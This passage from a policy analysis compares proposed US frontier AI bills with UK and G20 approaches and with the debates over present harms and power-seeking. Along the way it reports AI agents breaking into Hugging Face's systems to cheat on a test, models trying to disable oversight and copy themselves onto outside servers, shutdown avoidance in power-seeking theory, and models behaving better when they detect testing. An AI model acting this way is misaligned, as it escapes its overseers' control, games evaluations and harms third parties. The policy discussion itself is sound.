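The oldest of the five is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in the Senate in September 2025. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act were both introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, led by Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.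 Trahan has since revised the bill. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sponsors the MONITOR Act in the Senate. Jacobs published the SAFE AI Act as an outline on 19 November with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat.

| Bill | Models covered | When officials could act | Who would act | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Before release | Department of Energy | Release is illegal unless the developer takes part in testing |
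| AI Kill Switch Act | Generally, over $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | When a system can cause catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security, consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Orders ranging from a slowdown to a full shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Frontier models | During development or after release | Commerce Department | Suspension of development or deployment |
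| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Frontier models | In an emergency, when a model poses a serious and immediate danger | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Emergency orders to stop the model |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, because a developer could not release an advanced model until officials approved it. The FRONTIER Act is more permissive. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in December that Trahan's revised version would let the government block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards. This would give officials flexibility, but a company whose model they blocked could complain that nobody had told it what standard to meet.

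The SAFE AI Act would intervene the most in developers' internal operations. Transformer reported that the act would station government evaluators inside the companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such a liability rule would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI in July. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, and developers would probably release several new models by then.

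The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the most specific penalty, a fine of at least $1 million a day. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties, while Lieu and Moran mention none in their announcement. A duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism is hard to enforce without a penalty, because officials might not discover that a company had neglected the mechanism until they needed it. None of these bills includes a penalty comparable to the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill.

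Sponsors have also had to decide what happens to state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act was narrower and followed seven weeks later, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the act would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures by frontier developers. Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and by December none of the three latest proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would have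 overridden stronger state laws.

For a while in September, a sixth proposal looked likelier to pass than any of these. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which suggests that it would have done less about loss of control. The senators do not seem to have introduced it. Transformer's survey of the major proposals in early December described the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts.

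None of these proposals is federal law. Eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The leaders of Speaker Mike Johnson's party control the floor schedule, and Johnson had said on television a few days earlier that AI companies have a corporate responsibility to make their products safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

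### California, New York and Illinois

Companies already have to obey one of the state laws, California's SB 53. In force since January 2026, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and is the only one of the three to require an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California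 and New York laws also require developers to report some cases of a model deceiving them to evade controls, which the June federal draft did not. These laws can give officials and the public more information about what companies are doing, but California's does not give any official the power to stop a model.

### One model under two bills

Suppose an American company that earns several billion dollars a year from its models finishes training a new one in March, using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $300 million of computing power. Staff discover that the model can break into most corporate networks without help. In April the company starts using it for its own research, and in June it puts the model on sale. In July a customer's agents, running on the model, start breaking into hospital systems that nobody asked them to touch.

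Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the company would first have to join the Department of Energy's testing programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Government testers would attack the model as a determined criminal might, then give the company a formal report on the dangers they found.

The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to the model, so the company could still use it internally in April. It could also release the model in June. A release is illegal only if the developer fails to take part in the programme, so one that cooperated fully could receive an alarming report and still sell the model. Officials would have good information and could warn the company, the president or Congress, but the bill would give them no power to issue orders. If the company refused to take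 part, it would owe at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. A company of this size could pay that, but it would still be breaking the law.

The bill makes more sense as a way to learn what a permanent law should contain. It would give the energy secretary 360 days to recommend such a law to Congress.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would need a working means of throttling, suspending or shutting down the model, but it would not need anyone's permission in March, April or June. The government's role would begin in July, once the company had noticed and reported the intrusions. After the required consultations, the homeland security secretary could order the company to slow the model down, for example by limiting how many agents could run at once. If the attacks continued, the secretary could order a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve its records so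 that investigators could work out what had happened.

The shutdown switch could end the July attacks quickly, but only if somebody noticed them in time. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face breach. The switch would also work only on copies that the company controls. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, endorsed the bill and warned that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. If the imagined model had copied itself onto an outside server in April, a shutdown order in July would not have stopped that copy.

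Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, could have kept the model off the market in June. Only a power that covers development, like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, could have stopped the company from using the model in April.

### Whether the tests are good enough

Most of these proposals depend on finding out what a model can do, and testers are not yet very good at this. They can show that a model has a dangerous skill by getting it to use that skill. If they fail, the model may lack the skill, or they may not have found the right instructions or given it the right tools. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Officials who approve a model on this evidence could give the public false confidence, but they might never approve anything if they wait for proof of safety.

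Compulsory assessments also pose a practical difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that one proposed requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An agency without enough staff and equipment to test every frontier release would have to delay models it had not examined or let them through. Testing can also be dangerous, since government testers could make the same kind of configuration mistake as Anthropic and Meta.

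Supporters of binding rules can reply that several of the duties do not depend on good tests. A company can report an incident, protect a whistleblower or maintain a shutdown mechanism even if nobody can measure the model's abilities precisely. The law could also make the developer, which knows its model best, responsible for showing evidence of safety before release. This reply is reasonable for incident reports and shutdown powers, but weaker for approval before release, because somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

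Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy organisation Fathom, accepts that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law, and concludes that legislators should not lock detailed rules into law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls instead for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. These firms could update their methods faster than Congress could amend a statute. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that this industry would have to start almost from nothing, and that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent. It also regards legal liability for severe harm as the backstop that would give the other duties consequences. Liability would give companies a reason to look for dangers that no official test covers.

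### Whether companies would control the regulator

The other serious worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. Frontier AI looks especially vulnerable because a handful of companies employ many of the people who understand the technology and can pay far more than a government agency. Officials also need these companies' help to write workable rules.

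Companies can also shape the law before any regulator exists. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. OpenAI has been lobbying too, and Gold reported that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that Congress should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". That advice is sensible if the alternative is no law, but it would also suit a company that wanted Congress to settle for a modest one.

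Some critics fear the opposite result, rules so demanding that only the largest companies can afford to comply. They can point out that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Drafters have partly addressed this concern by exempting smaller firms. The Kill Switch Act applies only above a revenue threshold, and the June federal draft would have exempted developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less. A start-up would still have to prepare to comply once its revenue passed the threshold.

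The risk that companies will capture their regulator is a weak argument for keeping voluntary commitments, because companies already write their own rules and judge their own compliance under them. Even a fairly weak regulator could reduce their control. The risk is more useful as a guide to designing binding rules. Protected whistleblowers can tell the public what a friendly regulator has overlooked, and if federal legislation leaves state laws in force, a second set of officials can watch the same companies. Private verifiers need particular care, because a developer that chooses and pays its own assessor can look for a lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for favourable credit ratings.

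## The case for existing law and voluntary testing

Most governments prefer to apply existing laws to the ways people use AI, and to leave the testing of new models to security institutes that work by agreement with AI companies. They want neither a ban on superintelligence nor a new regulator for frontier developers. The British, Canadian and American governments all hold some version of this view.

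### Regulating AI where people use it

In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what talks the British government was holding with other countries about regulating superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September that most AI systems in Britain are "regulated at the point of use by our existing regulators" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

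Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to decide who gets a loan. The financial regulator already has rules on treating customers fairly, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, and equality law forbids discrimination. These rules apply whether a clerk or an AI model made the decision. If a hospital used the same model to read scans, it would answer to different officials, who understand what a missed tumour means for a patient. A general AI regulator would have to learn about both lending and medicine from scratch.

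Existing regulators can also act without waiting for Parliament. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether the social network X had complied with the Online Safety Act, at a time of concern about harmful output from X's chatbot, Grok. According to a UK Parliament committee transcript, the act does not cover every chatbot, and the government has said it intends to address this gap. Supporters of the use-based approach can see this as the system working, since officials found a specific gap and ministers promised to fill it.

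Lord Wood's word "most" allows for some exceptions. On frontier AI, he described how the AI Security Institute shares information with its foreign counterparts, which is not regulation. He was asked whether ministers were discussing an international regulatory approach, and he did not say.

### Testing by agreement

The Commons business committee hopes that a separate regulator would protect the institute's good relations with developers. But some officials fear that a new regulator could cause the institute to lose its early access to American models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Guardian.

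Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that government testers have national security information that the companies lack. A developer may not know which detail about a weapon is dangerous to reveal, because the reason is classified. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". But Germany, Brazil, Israel and China now have institutes too, and CEPA warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a confusing patchwork of tests. An international network of testing bodies, which Britain chairs and whose members include the United States and the European Union, could develop common methods without any country passing a law.

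Voluntary testing has already produced useful warnings. Constantin reports that the British institute found two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. A legal right of access would not by itself give the institute more people to run such tests. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, compared the institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

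Cooperation works less well when a company has something to hide, because a voluntary arrangement gives the institute no remedy.

### The danger of legislating too early

Ministers also worry that a law written now would regulate the wrong technology. The European Union's experience partly supports this concern. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, focusing mainly on particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before they could finish the act. Companies that had prepared for the original proposal then had to adjust to the revised one.

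Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in September that AI was still in its formative stages and that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". This advice is reasonable for most products but harder to follow if the first serious harm might be irreversible, as supporters of a ban fear.

Legislators could also use this argument to delay indefinitely, because AI will keep changing. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving a regulator broad powers and letting it update the technical rules.

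### The Carolina Principles

The United States took the case for restraint to the G20, a group of large economies, at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. On 2 September 2026 the members' ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which are not binding. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that every member, including China and Russia, supported the principles, and that national leaders would consider formally adopting them in December.

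The Star also reported that the document called on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. A White House official had said before the meeting that Washington would press for this (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). But the adopted text contains no advice against new regulators and never mentions AI by name, referring throughout to "emerging technologies". The press accounts may have relied on American officials' descriptions of the document. Rozen and Whittington, who covered the meeting for Reuters, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, described the principles to reporters on 1 September without providing a copy.

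In the adopted text, ministers agreed to aim to:

- apply existing rules for each sector to new technologies, "where appropriate"
- limit new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address
- consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", among other factors
- update existing rules when the technology outgrows them

The document is milder than its American hosts wanted. A minister can cite it against an AI bill, but so can a legislator who wants a frontier regulator, because an AI agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another company is surely a novel consideration. It also leaves each country free to develop its own policies. Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, but the available reports do not show who softened the wording.

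Under one of the principles, ministers agreed to support faster approval for pilot projects because "supervised environments carry lower risk". That may be true of a delivery drone on a closed course, but the intrusions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models over the summer all began in tests that the companies were supposed to be supervising.

The principles could still affect national debates. Stan notes that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that governments cite its language when they act at home. Rozen and Whittington observe that the American goals largely match those of the biggest AI companies, which want less regulation or to help write it. But Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, urged the G20 officials in his address to set up safety tests.

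### Growth through adoption

Most countries have no frontier AI company, so they can expect to gain mainly from using AI. Kratsios said after the G20 meeting that flexible policies designed to promote innovation "will drive economic growth and prosperity", according to MeriTalk. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services instead of developing it. If a new rule delayed a model's release in Britain, many of these organisations would have to wait, including hospitals that might have used it to treat patients sooner. Legislators can easily overlook such harms, because nobody can identify the patients who lost out.

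Supporters of regulation draw a different conclusion from the same facts. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that Britain's advantage will probably come from specialised AI and from applying existing models to particular uses. It argues that rules for frontier developers would fall on a few international companies, while British start-ups could build on their models with less worry about safety. Alex Sobel, who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that he wanted growth but did not think Britain could safely pursue it through AI while the most advanced systems went unregulated.

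The growth argument is therefore strongest against rules that burden every business using AI. It is weaker against duties that apply only to a few very rich developers, unless those developers respond by delaying their models or keeping them out of Britain.

### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wants a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", as Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported. At the Labour Party's conference in September, he said one reason for not introducing a bill was that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence.

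Breese reported that Narayan gave two reasons: Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build a superintelligence, and copyright law makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" using the transformer, the design behind today's leading models. Training such a model involves copying enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted.

John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material that it owns or has permission to use. Getting permission for large training datasets is difficult and expensive, which Buyers took to be Narayan's practical point. A developer that copies without permission is probably not committing a crime. The owners of the material can sue, but they might accept payment and let the developer keep the model.

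Copyright law is also a poor substitute for a ban because it doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. It could block the training of a harmless model on unlicensed novels but allow a dangerous one to be trained on fully licensed data. It is also hard to apply to training done abroad. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which Getty accused of training an image generator on its pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

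The government is trying to reduce one of Narayan's two obstacles, Britain's lack of infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, supports expanding the country's data centre capacity.

Narayan could have made a stronger argument that a ban in Britain would change little because nobody is likely to build a superintelligence there soon. That would be a reason to doubt the usefulness of a ban, but it would not show that one exists. Sobel's bill would also prohibit deploying or operating a system built elsewhere, which this argument does not cover.

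### Reynolds rejects a frontier AI law

Reynolds gave the government's fullest recent answer on 6 December, in an interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He rejected a legal requirement for outside testing of frontier models before release, calling it counter-productive.

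Reynolds objected that a British law to slow frontier development would have almost nobody to regulate, because that development is concentrated in the United States and China. A law could instead apply to models sold in Britain, but he worried that the country might then have "lost access to the frontier models". Business Quarter reports that he linked this to security, since Britain needs advanced AI to deal with the risks it creates. The day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had said that they were moving to stronger cryptography sooner than planned. A country without the best models might be slower to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

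Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies might accept those terms to keep British customers. Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing a law, as it briefly did in June when the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

Metreweli had called for independent testing the day before the interview. Business Quarter reports that she compared it to the safety assessments for aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. Reynolds may be less opposed to her than news reports suggested, since he objected to making testing compulsory and she wanted testing before release to become standard practice.

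Her comparison is awkward for ministers who favour regulation by sector. Aviation and medicine have the kind of expert regulators they admire, and those regulators require evidence of safety before the public can use a product. Ministers could reply that an aircraft has a known purpose, so an inspector knows what to check, while a general-purpose model may end up doing almost anything.

### Harm before anyone uses the model

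The critics' main reply is that rules on use come too late for harm that arises while a company is building or testing a model. The clearest example is the Hugging Face breach, where no bank, hospital or other customer was using the OpenAI models involved, so sector regulators had no "point of use" to supervise.

If the same thing had happened in Britain, existing law would have covered only parts of it. The Information Commissioner could have investigated if the models had reached personal data, and the victim could have sued. Prosecuting anyone for hacking would have been difficult, because the main offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and nobody at the company had noticed what the models were doing. None of these laws would have required the company to contain its tests properly.

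oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that regulation at the point of use works well for some issues. The post calls for additional safety requirements on the models themselves, including compulsory testing before deployment, and complains that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". A flaw in a widely used model could appear in banks, hospitals and government offices at once, and it would be more efficient to find it in the model than to leave several regulators to discover it separately. But a duty to test before deployment would not have covered the companies' own tests, where the summer's incidents began.

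Ministers do not deny that development can be dangerous, but they say Britain should deal with the danger through the institute's testing and an international agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Business Quarter reports that he has kept open the option of introducing protections before those negotiations finish. The government's own amendment on AI cyber incidents suggests that ministers already see a gap in existing law.

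This answer makes the dispute partly about timing. If countries agree to independent verification, making companies submit to it would probably require the kind of legal duty that Reynolds rejects for Britain acting alone. The plan also depends heavily on the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers and spent September urging the same group of countries to regulate less.

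## The case for putting present harms first

Some legislators and campaigners agree that existing law is failing, but they want parliaments to start with the harms AI already causes: biased decisions, surveillance, unsafe chatbots and lost work. Many of them also think talk of human extinction gets in the way of addressing these harms. *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026), an opinion article in PoliticsHome, mentions claims that AI will destroy "us", then turns to the question of how technology is working for people now.

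Present harms have victims who can give evidence, while no superintelligence has harmed anyone yet. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image can tell a committee what happened to her, and a lawyer can explain which law failed. In Canada, the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 changed the debate about chatbots in a way that no forecast had.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

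The British parliament's most detailed case for acting on present harms is *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026. The committee has 12 members from both Houses: six Labour, three Conservative, two Liberal Democrat and one crossbencher (a peer with no party). It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions.

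Witnesses described AI that makes sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and facial recognition that scans people in public without their consent. They also described systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. People often do not know that AI was involved in a decision about them, and if they find out, there may be nobody who can explain the result. A faulty system can also harm many people quickly.

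Job losses fit this approach less well. The committee's workplace example concerns unfair treatment of staff, not unemployment. A company that lawfully replaces a clerk with software usually hasn't violated anyone's rights, so legislators who worry about jobs will need other tools, such as tax and labour law.

Ministers say that existing regulators cover most AI at the point of use, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks this is too late. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee explains that British law mostly applies once somebody deploys a system, which puts the responsibility on users instead of designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk. Large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have less money and are less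 able to prevent the harm. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

The committee wants an AI bill that imposes heavier duties on riskier systems. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that tools for shopping or planning social events would face light requirements, while systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The bill would also make some uses illegal. The committee suggests including subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, with a public consultation to settle the list. The bill would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on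 AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified.

The committee's plan would impose duties along the whole supply chain. For example, an employer might reject a job applicant after she gets a low score from a screening tool that one company built using another company's model. The employer may know the least about why the tool marks some people down, but current law mainly targets organisations in its position. Under the plan, all three organisations would have to exercise due diligence to prevent an unacceptable risk to her rights, with duties that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk. The model's developer might have to test it for bias, and the recruitment company might have to check the effects of its own changes. The employer would have to tell the applicant that it was using AI, and for what purpose. Having a manager approve each rejection would not be enough to satisfy the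 law, because the committee does not regard the mere presence of a person as meaningful human involvement.

A single independent statutory body would hear concerns about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Regulators had warned the committee in February that legal powers alone would not be enough, and the hearing suggested that closer cooperation and more money were also needed.

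The committee would also prohibit artificial general intelligence (usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most tasks) and superintelligence where they risk "widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control. This is close to a bill that Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, introduced the day before members agreed the report's text. But the committee did not advertise the proposal, and neither the report's summary nor the announcement mentions superintelligence. Lord Alton, who chaired sessions of the inquiry, had used warnings of extinction as context for it. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, Alton (2025) recalled quoting Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats.

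Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the government's deadline for responding passed with no commitments, and that the group and others wrote to the prime minister and the AI minister to complain.

### The argument from power-seeking

People who want to put present harms first often claim both that the argument for extinction risk is weak and that attention to it crowds out other harms. Either claim could be true without the other. If parliaments had time for everything, considering a weak argument might do no damage. Even if the argument is sound, considering it might leave them less time for people whom AI is hurting now.

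The philosopher David Thorstad has made both claims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on the first. He examines one of the two most central arguments for extinction risk, using a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
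3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Supporters usually defend the third and fourth steps with instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all try to get it. Thorstad replies that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it, and may pursue some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for extinction risk works only if agents care so little about anything else that they would accept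 the ruin of humanity to gain power.

One reason to expect such agents is that training often goes wrong. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening the chests they were for. Thorstad accepts that advanced systems will have some bad goals, but he argues that bad goals need not be dangerous. An agent slightly too keen on people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but not dangerous. He also argues that language models understand what people mean much better than those simple agents. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

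That test is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer and still act differently during a long task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acknowledged that they were breaking their instructions, but they were trying to cheat on a test, not take over the world. The incident undermines Thorstad's confidence in models' moral understanding but supports his distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it.

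Other researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, how well it could expect to do from there on average, across the different goals it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V<sub>best</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V<sub>best</sub> is the most total reward the agent can collect from that state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. E means the average over the possible goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still collect, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

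Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to give an agent more power. This result depends on counting possible goals. For example, an agent might be able to settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being shut down. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to those states, only a tenth give shutdown the highest reward, so most of the resulting agents would avoid it. The researchers conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

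Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is different from wanting to disempower humanity. An agent might keep its options open for a benign purpose, such as saving whales. He also shows that a small change to the setting reverses the result. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counted sheep, the same theorem would suggest that most agents would go there and stay. A clever agent might recognize the trick and avoid those states, but then the number of states would not reliably predict its behavior. Developers also do not choose an agent's goals at random, just as a person raised to help others does not avoid becoming a robber by chance, even though he could commit many crimes.

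These are good objections to the theorem, but they show only that nobody has proved that advanced AI will seek catastrophic power. Thorstad likewise concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim, and that the political attention given to extinction needs a correspondingly strong argument. A legislator could accept most of his paper and still support a ban as a precaution. Rules on testing and containment depend even less on whether AI will seek power, because the models that escaped in July did not need to seek power to cause damage.

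Another group of sceptics accepts that superintelligence could be dangerous but expects people to stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice is "don't build one". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) agree that people will have chances to intervene, but doubt that the later ones, such as switching the system off, would work if it were far cleverer than its operators. Pinker's advice is also a weak reason to oppose legislation, since companies are trying to build superintelligence and a law is the usual way to stop them.

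### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. It begins by claiming that such talk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals on AI that does not exist yet.

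Proponents then argue that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm AI does today. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch have urged people to concentrate on known harms. So did Nick Clegg when he ran global affairs at Meta, which suggests that the argument can also suit a company that would prefer no rules for its most advanced models.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the launch of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates in their industries, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills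 on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data could reduce discrimination but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, so some readers will want to check the reasoning. A bigger limitation is that much of the evidence concerns public attention, which can grow to include more subjects, whereas parliamentary time is much harder to expand. A government that plans only one AI bill has to choose what goes into it. In October 2025, a witness told the human rights committee that British ministers had described their promised bill as being about "tomorrow's models,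 not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the impact of systems such as ChatGPT, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

This is the best British evidence for the distraction argument, because it concerns the scope of an actual law. But ministers have not introduced that bill either, so frontier rules cannot have used up the time that present harms needed. A government that prefers light regulation has held back action on both. Sobel also led a campaign for each cause in the same week, which counts against the idea that the two must compete.

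### Clauses that both sides could support

Legislators who disagree about the risk of extinction can still vote for some of the same clauses, and liability may be the easiest to agree on. The human rights committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and the SAFE AI Act has a liability rule for frontier developers. A well-drafted clause could help both a rejected job applicant and a company hacked by a runaway AI agent.

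A duty to report incidents could also serve both purposes, but only if the law defined "incident" broadly. California's reporting rule for frontier developers would not require a police force to report that its facial recognition software had led to a wrongful arrest. Legislators could extend the duty to serious breaches of people's rights, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. The authorities would then receive far more reports, and a small agency might overlook a report that a model had escaped from a test environment.

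Outside auditors need access to a model whether they are testing it for racial bias or for hacking skills. A law that gave them access would let them test for both, although few firms would be good at both.

Some critics go further and argue that measures against carelessness and misuse make special work on superintelligence largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues agree that such measures would reduce many serious risks, but reply that regulators may need to study extreme cases to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most.

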